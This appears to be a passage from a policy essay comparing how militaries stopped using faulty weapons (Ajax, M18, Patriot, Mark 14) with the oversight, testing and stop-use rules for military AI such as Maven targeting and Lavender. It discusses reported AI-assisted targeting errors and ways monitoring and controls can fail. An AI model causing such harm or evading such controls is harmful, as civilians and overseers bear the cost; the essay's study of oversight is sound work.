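Users reported harm years before the Army declared Ajax ready. Irwin Mitchell, the law firm representing injured testers, states in *Ajax armoured vehicle personnel suffer hearing loss* that the Ministry of Defence's own documents show the ministry knew of noise and vibration risks in 2019 but let the work continue. The firm has an interest in the claim, but the Army did pause trials in 2021. One proposed remedy was extra ear protection for the crew.

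In early November 2025 the ministry declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, meaning the Army could send a squadron of the vehicles on operations. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, had first asked senior officials for written assurances that Ajax was safe. Within weeks of the declaration, between 30 and 35 soldiers fell ill during Titan Storm, an exercise on Salisbury Plain. Pollard ordered the Army to stop using Ajax for training, and in December he halted the trials too. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he withdrew Ajax's initial operating capability and removed the program's senior responsible officer.

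The owners' main argument is that Ajax is safe when soldiers maintain and use it properly. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that Army safety investigators had found noise and vibration below the legal limits. For the soldiers' symptoms, they pointed to a combination of causes, including wrong track tension, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, poor air inside the vehicle, uneven training and cold. A panel of 51 independent experts later agreed that the vehicle was safe within its correct limits and made 41 recommendations, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026). The ministry added that the strategic case for Ajax still stood because the Army plans to use it to find targets for its long-range weapons.

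The argument about maintenance calls for the same caution as the Army's advice to clean the M16. The soldiers on Titan Storm were ordinary users on an ordinary exercise, and a vehicle that makes them ill when its tracks are at the wrong tension needs either better upkeep or a design that requires less of it. The ministry has in effect accepted that the vehicle needs both. In November 2026 it approved another £2.2 billion, mostly to maintain and operate the fleet but also for an automatic track tensioner, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). This raises the total to £8.5 billion for 589 vehicles, or about £14 million each.

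The ministry published an independent review by Jonathan Simcock on the same day. Simcock found that the ministry had declared Ajax ready too early and had not listened to soldiers. He found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, and blamed optimism bias and poor communication instead.

The lack of an alternative is a reason to repair Ajax, but not to rush it into use. Pausing it reduced training time and left a gap in the Army's future plans, but Britain was not fighting a war with these vehicles, so the pause did not leave soldiers under fire without protection. The money already spent is not a reason to continue or to cancel. A fair comparison would weigh the cost of finishing Ajax against the cost and delay of buying something else.

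Pollard cautiously resumed trials first, with a few vehicles under close control, and kept the 23 vehicles from the exercise away from soldiers. He also gave named Army officers separate responsibility for operating and maintaining the vehicle, so that the wish to use it would not override safety. By July the Army had accepted 16 more vehicles, and limited training had resumed by the end of November.

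### A stop that may have been unnecessary

On July 20, 2025, a shot from another airman's M18 pistol killed Airman Brayden Lovan at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. According to the first accounts, the gun had gone off by itself. The next day, Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's land-based nuclear missiles and bombers, paused its use of the M18 and told guards to carry M4 rifles instead (*AFGSC pauses use of M18 Modular Handgun System*).

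The suspicion had some basis, because owners of the P320, the civilian version of the pistol, were suing its manufacturer, Sig Sauer, claiming that the gun fired without a trigger pull. Some units in another Air Force command also restricted the pistol. The other services kept using it, according to Wyoming Truth's *Air Force Says Sig Sauer Pistols are Safe After Airman's Death* (2025).

The story that the gun went off by itself was false. According to the 90th Missile Wing's *Court Martial Summary*, investigators determined that the other airman had put the pistol to Lovan's chest with his finger on the trigger. Laboratory tests found no defect in the weapon. In October 2025, two witnesses pleaded guilty to making the false statements that had at first led investigators to believe the pistol fired accidentally.

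By then the pistol was back in service. The command had inspected all 7,970 of its M18s and found problems with 191, or 2.4 percent, mainly worn parts. On August 25, five weeks after the pause began, guards resumed carrying the pistols that had passed, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC Completes M18 Handgun Inspection, Returns to Service*. The rest of the Air Force also inspected its pistols. Slayton (2026), in *Final Air Force review finds M18 pistols 'safe, reliable'*, gives the final count as 113,479 inspected, with 98.6 percent in satisfactory condition. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF releases final results of M18 MHS supplemental inspection* reported that no inspected weapon had a condition that could have made it fire by itself.

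An inspection of this kind can find worn or broken parts, but it may miss a weakness in the design, because a pistol with that weakness would look the same as the others. Firing tests can help reveal such a weakness. In August 2026 the Pentagon reported that more than 1.5 million test rounds had given no reason to doubt the pistol, and that every alleged case it had investigated was caused by a pulled trigger. Soldier Systems Daily's *US Military Affirms SIG SAUER M17 and M18 as "Safe and Reliable"* (2026) reproduces a press release from the manufacturer with those findings. Together, the evidence strongly suggests that the pistol was sound.

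The pause was still a reasonable decision, because stopping was cheap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real defect would kill one person in the command each year, or 0.083 a month, and that guarding bases without pistols for a month carries a risk equal to 0.001 deaths. Stopping is worthwhile if

*chance that the defect is real × 0.083 > 0.001*

which holds whenever that chance is above about 1.2 percent. On July 21 the command had a dead airman, a report of a holstered gun firing and a civilian controversy about the same design. A commander could fairly have put the chance much higher than that. If the guards had had no rifles, the required chance would have been many times greater.

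The false alarm took the pistols out of use for five weeks, which made some guard duties more awkward, and the publicity may have made airmen trust the weapon less. The command addressed those doubts by inspecting the pistols and returning those that passed to their users. The bases also added checks of the parts that had shown the most wear.

### How much the fallback explains

| Weapon | Fallback | Cost of stopping | Time to a stop |
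|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14's magnetic exploder | Contact firing with the same torpedo | Low, though the contact exploder was also faulty | About 10 months in the Pacific Fleet, 19 in Australia |
| M16 | M14 | Heavier rifle and ammunition, two supply lines | No stop |
| Falcon, in Olds's wing | Sidewinder | Rewiring aircraft | Soon after Olds's own failed shots |
| V-22 | 15 Greyhounds for the Navy, helicopters for the Marines | Harder missions | One week after the crash, but years after the first gearbox risk studies |
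| Ajax | No equivalent vehicle | Lost training and a delayed capability | Days after Titan Storm, but years after the first reports |
| M18 | M4 | Very low | One day |

The quality of the fallback does not predict very well how quickly militaries stopped using a weapon. The Pacific Fleet gave up little by switching to contact firing, but took ten months to do it. Ajax had no equivalent fallback, and Pollard stopped its use within days of the exercise. War explains some of the difference, because the last three weapons in the table were not in battle when their owners stopped using them.

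The kind of fault probably matters too. The Osprey, Ajax and apparently the M18 injured or killed their own users, which officials could not ignore. The torpedo, the rifle and the Falcon mostly failed to harm the enemy, so users had to argue that something should have happened and didn't. Soldiers died because their M16s jammed, but the enemy killed them, so the rifle's share of the blame was easier to dispute. The Army's current rules on safety messages also tend to give more weight to faults that harm users.

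### Why the famous cases cannot give a rate

People know about the Mark 14 and the M16 because the services handled them badly. A fault fixed within two weeks rarely gets a congressional hearing or a book. The Osprey pause of February 2023, when the services grounded some aircraft until mechanics had replaced one part, is already much less well known than the crash nine months later. False alarms are usually forgotten too, and the M18 false alarm is well known partly because the death that prompted it turned out to involve a crime and a cover-up.

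This is selection bias, in which the cases available for study differ systematically from the cases that occurred. Suppose a military faces 100 real faults and stops 80 promptly and 20 too late. Historians write about 15 of the 20 late stops and only two of the 80 prompt ones. A reader of those 17 cases concludes that the military stops too late 88 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent.

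Suppose instead that it stops 60 of the 100 faults too late. With the same chances of attention, historians cover 45 late stops and one prompt stop, so the reader's figure is 98 percent. The true rate of late stops has tripled, but the published record looks almost the same, so readers can hardly use it to tell a fairly good system from a bad one.

Withdrawing a usable weapon leaves even less evidence of a mistake than keeping a defective one. If soldiers die for lack of the weapon, their deaths look like ordinary losses to the enemy, so the battles in which stopping did harm are hard to identify. A history based on scandals will therefore make stopping look safer than it is.

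The famous cases can still show how a delay happens, however common or rare such delays are. For instance, the two torpedo commands had the same exploder but different orders, and comparing them would be just as informative if every other weapon in the Navy had worked perfectly.

Estimating a rate requires a complete list of cases that officials drew up before anyone knew how each would end, such as all the safety messages an army sent in a decade or all the defect reports on one kind of equipment. The GAO's work on the Osprey comes close to providing such a list for one type of aircraft. Of the 79 safety risk assessments the program office had identified since 2010, 34 were still open or under monitoring in June 2025, including six about general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes. The program had closed the other 45, or 57 percent, and few of those are likely to have made the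 news. But Congress asked about the Osprey because it had crashed, so these figures may not hold for aircraft that attracted no attention.

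## Whether the same causes are present in military AI

The Patriot missile system links the older weapons to military AI. By 2003 its computer classified approaching objects, and in automatic mode it fired unless a soldier intervened. Engineers had written its rules by hand, whereas modern AI learns from data. But Patriot crews, much like users of military AI, supervised a machine that worked faster than they could check it.

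American Patriot units had 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine of them with Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, as Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and an Army general asked his laboratory to explain the losses.

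### Two aircraft in ten days

Early on March 23 the Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it. The Patriot battery's computer had labeled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for that label were broad enough to fit a landing airplane because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado did not answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power without the crew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers could not see the wider air picture.

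The British inquiry says the soldiers had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), Theodore Postol, the MIT critic of Patriot's Gulf War record, asked how the computer could have confused the Tornado, which was flying slower than sound, with an anti-radiation missile. The only such missile in the area was the HARM, an American weapon that flew at about twice the speed of sound.

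The Army kept using Patriot after this loss but changed how crews operated it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries left the computer in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but no missile would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time for a second look.

On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who controlled the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the computer was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew toward the false track and switched on its own seeker, which detected the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

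The standby rule was a partial stop, and it failed because "ready", which had described a launcher's condition, now also released a shot that the computer had already chosen. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him, which Hawley considered unfair.

After the first loss, the Army could have issued a narrower order telling crews not to fire at targets classified as anti-radiation missiles. If Postol was right that the only such missile in the area was American, this would have sacrificed almost no protection. The order would have dealt with the fault that had just killed two people, though it would not have saved White, whose aircraft was near a false ballistic missile track.

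After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled air defense, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Hawley writes that this took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

### What the Army knew before the war

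Hawley's review of two decades of records found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot mislabeling aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach crew training or operating procedures. In the terms used for the torpedoes, a test had confirmed the defect, but the responsible offices had not accepted it in a way that helped the crews.

The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft was also known to be unreliable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, said the equipment's poor performance in the war was "not exactly a surprise" because it had performed badly in many exercises. The panel could not understand why nobody had pushed through a fix. Robert Riggs, a reporter traveling with a Patriot unit, described crews seeing missiles on their screens that did not exist. Once, a representative of the manufacturer,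 Raytheon, ran into a command post shouting not to shoot.

Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that using Patriot in automatic mode would lead to trouble, but system and training developers ignored it. After the losses, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

The Army's confidence in Patriot came largely from the system's inflated record in the 1991 Gulf War, and that confidence made the next war more dangerous. Crews in 1991 believed that Patriot almost never failed. Later studies drastically cut the estimate of its success, but the Army had left the war with even more trust in the automatic mode. It taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing in which officials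 admitted that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to follow friendly aircraft.

When tests did show that crews struggled to supervise the computer, the system's developers usually called it a training problem that units could fix later. Hawley found that most of these problems never got fixed, and he includes his own colleagues in the criticism. The Army had similarly blamed jammed M16s on soldiers not cleaning them.

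The fault was also easy to underrate because shootdowns were rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the month of fighting, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5 percent chance of producing a shootdown. Yet friendly aircraft were so common, and enemy missiles so rare, that 18 percent of Patriot's engagements were with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, since no ballistic missile that it engaged did any damage. That judgment is correct, but a commander who heard only about the success against missiles, or only about the danger to friendly aircraft, would have been badly informed.

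In 2006 the Army tested a software upgrade intended to correct the faults of 2003, but Hawley's team again saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that had caused them. The Army's request for conditional release of the upgrade mostly left this out and included what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments.

### The offices that judge military AI

The Pentagon did not design the large AI models it now uses, so it has less pride invested in them than the Bureau of Ordnance had in its own designs. It can also change suppliers. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it raised the number of companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. An official who dislikes one model can recommend another without admitting a mistake.

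The officials do have a stake in AI being adopted. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has the main responsibility both for spreading AI through the department and for overseeing "Responsible AI", the department's name for keeping AI systems safe and trustworthy. Until August 2025 the office reported to the deputy secretary. It now reports to the official responsible for research and engineering, who is also supposed to speed up AI projects.

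The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, when the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the same GAO findings. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during that gap they had run into problems they could have worked on together. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

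GAO also asked ten military organizations about one AI project each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that respondents for four projects said no project requirement matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and respondents for three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten selected cases do not establish how common these gaps are across all 378, but they show that some projects had no agreed standard against which a user could report a failure.

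This looks more like the disorder behind the M16, when test results went to one project manager and nobody above him saw them. None of it is evidence of denial, but the incentives for denial are in place. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 ranks projects by speed and impact, and it makes usage one of the main grounds for deciding which to keep funding. It also puts the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI under review. A manager who reports that soldiers should use a tool less therefore weakens the case for funding his own program.

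Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to correct such a bias. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, points out that a judge notices when a chatbot invents a court case, whereas classification and legal privileges shield military systems from that kind of exposure. For example, the military took more than 20 months to publish its investigation of the F/A-18 loss, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

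### Thirty days to field a model

The strategy Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026 requires suppliers to make it possible to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, as a "primary procurement criterion" (Department of War, 2026). It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by law.

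Because the board can waive only requirements that are "not in law", it cannot waive the realistic operational and live-fire tests that Congress has required for major weapons since the 1980s. It can waive the department's own rules, which cover much of what happens before software reaches its users. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, also called for AI that is reliable and controllable. But according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the memorandum named no office to ensure this, directed no money to the work, and kept the one-month target.

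The Pentagon's independent testers meanwhile have less capacity to help. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, partly because of the M16, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by the government watchdog group POGO. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth described the eliminated functions as redundant or not required by law, and expected to save $300 million a year.

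The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs to 173. POGO gives a drop from 251 to 152, but it counts only programs under oversight for operational testing. One of the programs dropped was the Army's new rifle, the XM7, although the testers had said in their latest annual report that it had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

Military Times reports that the reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on the Pentagon's fast track for new equipment, which is outside the office's formal mandate. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on programs in fields they did not know well, and that the services might use the fast track to avoid tests (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). In August the office removed all its public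 reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to object (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

Whether 30 days is too short depends on what the tests have to find. If a model makes a serious error in one task out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once, by the formula used for the torpedoes. That many trials would have been far too expensive at $10,000 a torpedo. A computer can run 3,000 trials of a language model in a day, so 30 days is enough time for them.

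The slow part is preparing trials that resemble the real work and have known answers. If a system only finds vehicles in photographs, testers can check it against labeled pictures. A general model does many tasks, and its reliability varies greatly among them. Kane and Chaudhry report that leading models of 2025 gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions on HalluLens, a test of whether models invent facts. A result for one model on one task is therefore weak evidence about other models or tasks.

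Testing people together with the system takes the longest. Newport tested torpedoes without crews, and when the Army tested Patriot, it assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes and never checked whether they could. A team with 30 days can measure a model's error rate but will have trouble finding out how often a tired analyst catches the errors.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. U.S. Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff pick targets. At the time, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over its limits on Claude's use. Kane and Chaudhry report that the command generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the opening of the 2003 invasion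 of Iraq, and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They also cite a book about Maven that gives the highest rate as 5,000 targets in a day.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that because many people can work at once. If every target needed a ten-minute review, seven people working around the clock could get through 1,000, and about 35 could get through 5,000, which is a number a large headquarters can find. So the pace does not by itself force careless checking, and the military still chooses how many reviewers to provide and how long each review should take.

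The argument that a faulty weapon is better than none is weaker for Maven than it was for submarines in 1942 or Patriot in 1990. Without Maven, American staffs could have chosen targets as they did in earlier wars, which was slower but worked. A slower campaign can leave an enemy with more missiles to fire back, but troops would not have been left defenseless. This fallback may weaken with time, because staffs that stop choosing targets without software may lose the ability, as Patriot officers did with aircraft.

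Wartime pressure can keep operations going after a failure. After the Tornado loss in 2003, an American general said of air operations, "We cannot afford a pause" (PBS, 2003).

### Lavender and Minab

In Gaza the Israeli military has used AI tools called Lavender and Habsora, and Sullivan writes that they helped it go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said the army approved its use even though a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. If both figures were right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. Some officers said they had spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike.

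The Israeli military denied this, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Sullivan calls the system's real performance "unknown and hotly debated", and no outsider has the records that would settle the debate.

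The two accounts differ mainly over how people used the software. A database that ranks suspects remains a reference tool if analysts investigate its entries, but becomes a target list if they approve them without looking further. If the officers are right, Lavender is an unusually clear case of a known defect, because a test had measured the fault and commanders had accepted it for the sake of speed, a decision that neither a stubborn design office nor a bad test would explain.

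The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

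These explanations would call for different fixes. If an old entry in a database still showed the school as a military site, a human analyst using that database could have made the same mistake, and replacing the AI model would not help. If the software ranked the target highly despite newer evidence, the software is at fault. If somebody raised a warning and nobody acted on it, the procedure is at fault. The system's logs could probably show which of these happened, but they are not public, and that matters more here than any general opinion about AI.

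### The argument for speed

Hegseth and his officials argue that delay is also dangerous. He wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not do exactly what its users want. He reasoned similarly in his 2025 speech on acquisition risk. Announcing the strategy, he said that the department now treats obstacles to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

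AI gives this view an argument that torpedoes did not. New models are usually better than old ones, so the alternative to an untested new model is an older and less capable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks. The new one makes 50, unless it has a hidden fault, in which case it makes 200. Switching at once reduces the expected number of errors if

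*p × 200 + (1 − p) × 50 < 100*

where *p* is the chance of a hidden fault. That holds for any *p* below one in three, so a military could tolerate quite a lot of bad releases and still gain by switching. Advocates add that soldiers who use a tool will find problems that no laboratory would, and the strategy asks for their feedback "within days not years".

Critics accept part of this. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many internal barriers overdue, but they object that the department did not build the staff and testing capacity to go with it. They argue that a hurried evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators stop using a tool that fails in ways nobody warned them about. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which suggests that paperwork was not the only thing slowing it down.

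Sullivan objects that when a targeting system fails, the people most likely to be harmed are civilians near the target, who have no say in whether the military keeps using it. A company that releases a bad product, by contrast, loses customers and may face lawsuits, so it has reason to be careful. Sullivan adds that the law weighs civilian harm strike by strike, so a system that finds many more lawful targets can greatly increase the total harm even if it makes no mistakes.

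In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defense analyst Branko Ruzic responds to the claim that testing takes too much time. He argues that a few weeks of testing prevent the much longer pause that would follow if an AI system led one ally to kill another's troops. He also says that no program manager would field a missile without live-fire tests. But the Bureau of Ordnance did much the same with its magnetic exploder, so his comparison works better as a warning than as a description of what militaries do.

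The advocates' calculation depends on *p*, and only testing can show how large it is. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, so a wrong word in a memo counts as much as a wrong building in a target list. The strategy sets the same 30-day goal for models that write memos and models that help choose what to bomb. The case for speed is strong for office work, but for targeting it needs evidence about the particular system, which the strategy gives officials little reason to collect.

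### How AI faults differ from hardware faults

Military AI is much easier to repair than the earlier weapons were. The corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran after its release, and moving the Mark 14 torpedo's pressure sensor took more than a year after the official notice of the fault. A military can replace a model on a central server, or return to the previous version, in minutes. It therefore nearly always has a fallback, which weakens the excuse that stopping would leave troops with nothing. Replacing a model is harder on drones and vehicles that are out of contact, and returning to the old version is possible only if somebody has kept it running and approved. A hasty repair can also do damage, as it did when programmers corrected Patriot's clock conversion in some places but not others.

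Copies of an AI model share every fault, whereas only about half of the German torpedoes had leaking balance chambers and only 2.4 percent of one Air Force command's M18s needed attention. Ruzic warns that a classification error in an AI system would appear at every post running it, while the Tornado's loss involved one battery. Shared faults also make double checks less useful. If two posts each mislabel one friendly vehicle in 100, and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same vehicle once in 10,000 times. If both run the same model on the same picture, they will be wrong together once in 100 times, and the second post's agreement will increase confidence in the label without making it more reliable.

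One advantage of copying is that a fault found in one copy of a model exists in all of them, so one well-run test can confirm a defect for an entire military, and a single correction can reach every copy. The Air Force, by contrast, had to inspect 113,479 pistols one by one.

A soldier can tell when a rifle jams, but a wrong target recommendation may look exactly like a right one, with precise coordinates and a confident explanation. Ruzic describes a system that labels an allied tank hostile with 89 percent confidence. That number reflects how closely the tank resembles the system's training data, and it can be read as the chance that the label is right only if somebody has checked the system's confidence against its results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that interfaces can lead even highly trained users such as pilots to rely too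 much on automation.

The Mark 14 had a version of this problem, since captains recorded premature explosions as hits. It may be worse with AI targeting, because a bomb that destroys the wrong building still explodes as it should. Sullivan cites military research that attributes about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, mostly before such systems existed, to misidentification. The person who learns of the mistake is often a survivor, who cannot file a deficiency report. Harm to crews forced militaries to act on the Osprey and Ajax, but a targeting system's mistakes do not put that kind of pressure on its users.

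Frequent updates can also hide a fault if the error count restarts with each version. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses, a unit uses it 5,000 times a month, and the rule is to stop after three such errors. If the unit keeps the same version for six months, it has about a 58 percent chance of seeing at least three errors. If a new version with the same fault arrives every month and the count restarts each time, the chance of triggering the rule is 1.4 percent in any one month and about 8 percent over six months.

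The reset would be fair if every update removed the old faults, but the 2006 Patriot test shows that a new version can keep them. With AI, testers can easily check for old faults by running the inputs that caused earlier failures through the new version, which they could not do with a torpedo that had sunk. This only works if the military has kept the inputs. American commanders declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots in the Gulf War, and Postol inferred from the British report that the battery that shot down the Tornado 12 years later did not have its recorder running.

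## What a stop-use rule for military AI would have to say

The United States and its allies have already promised to be able to switch off an AI system that misbehaves. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", requires that people be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behavior. NATO adopted a similar principle in 2021. More than 50 states have endorsed the nonbinding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for the same ability.

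But an off switch would not have helped in the earlier cases. Any Patriot crew could shut down its computer, and a submarine's crew could disable the magnetic exploder with one adjustment. Those forces lacked a rule about when to do it and who had to decide.

### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The most detailed American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts even a perceived loss of intended function as a failure. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, retest the software after changes, and give operators clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

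Those reviews all take place before the weapon reaches troops. For a weapon already in service, the directive sets no number of failures that requires reconsidering it, gives no deadline, and names no official who must decide whether to withdraw it. The retest after software changes could be part of a return-to-service test, but the directive does not link it to a decision to stop using a weapon.

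The directive may not apply to software like Maven, because a person approves each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that finds and ranks targets as a weapon system, which would require changing the definitions.

An update is due. As of March 2026, the latest revision dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). President Trump's memorandum of June 5 then ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending and wanted tighter definitions, not an overhaul. No new version appears to have been published by early December. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that approval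 does not make them law.

The Army's safety messages are a better model than any of these texts because they name a decision-maker, set time limits and state the conditions for returning equipment to use. But they do not specify how many failures are too many, and a tool that mislabels vehicles without obvious signs of error might never prompt one.

### A number that forces a decision

If poor tests kept faulty weapons in service, the remedy is for the force to set the number of failures that will make it stop using a weapon, and to set it before counting begins. The torpedo dispute showed why the number must be set first, since crews and the Bureau of Ordnance never agreed on how many premature explosions would prove a defect.

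A stop-use trigger needs records of how the system performed. For each output, the system should store the input, the model version, the model's answer and confidence level, and what the operator then did. Someone must later add what the target turned out to be. Without the input, testers cannot check whether a repaired model still fails on the same case.

In war, nobody knows what most targets really were, because the vehicles are burned out or behind enemy lines. The cases that analysts can check may be the easy ones. A force can partly solve this problem by mixing in images whose contents it already knows, such as its own vehicles on exercise or sites that several other sources have confirmed. The resulting error rate will be rough, but a rough count from a random sample is better than the reports that units choose to send in, which made the M16 look about 40 times as reliable in Southeast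 Asia as in Panama.

A fixed number need not take judgment away from the commander. The rule can make a partial stop automatic when that number is reached and still let a named officer keep the system running by signing a written reason. An enemy who learned the number might try to force a stop by feeding the system decoys, so the force can publish the rule but keep the number secret.

### A worked example

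The numbers in this example are invented. A brigade uses a tool that labels vehicles in drone images as hostile or not hostile. Tests before fielding found that 2 percent of its labels were wrong, and the commander accepted that rate. The tool produces 3,000 labels a month, and reviewers who had no part in the original decisions check 300 chosen at random. The brigade wants to find out quickly if the error rate has risen to 6 percent.

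At a 2 percent error rate the reviewers should find about 6 errors, and at 6 percent about 18, so the trigger has to lie between those numbers. The table uses the same counting formula as the torpedo example.

| Trigger (errors in 300) | Chance of a false stop in a month (true rate 2%) | Chance of at least one false stop in a year | Chance of missing the decline in a month (true rate 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
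| 10 | 8.2% | 64% | 1.3% |
| 11 | 4.1% | 39% | 2.7% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 21% | 5.0% |
| 13 | 0.8% | 9% | 8.5% |
| 14 | 0.3% | 4% | 13.5% |

A trigger of 12 looks reasonable. It would stop a sound tool about once every four or five years, and a tool that had got worse would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through a month unnoticed. The annual column matters because a sound tool is tested twelve times a year and could fail by chance each time. A trigger of 10 would produce at least one false stop in most years, even though the risk in any single month seems low. After two or three false stops, the brigade would probably start ignoring the rule.

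The best trigger also depends on what would replace the tool. If analysts can label the images themselves with a few hours' delay, a false stop does little harm and the brigade can set the trigger at 11. If the tool is a convoy's only warning of ambushes, 13 or 14 makes more sense.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every error. If they notice only half, a tool that is wrong 6 percent of the time will appear to be wrong 3 percent of the time, and the count will reach 12 in only about 19 percent of months. The brigade can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing in images it knows are mislabeled.

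If the tool contributed to an attack on friendly troops or civilians, the brigade should suspend the function involved without waiting for a count of failures, and keep it suspended until somebody has read the logs.
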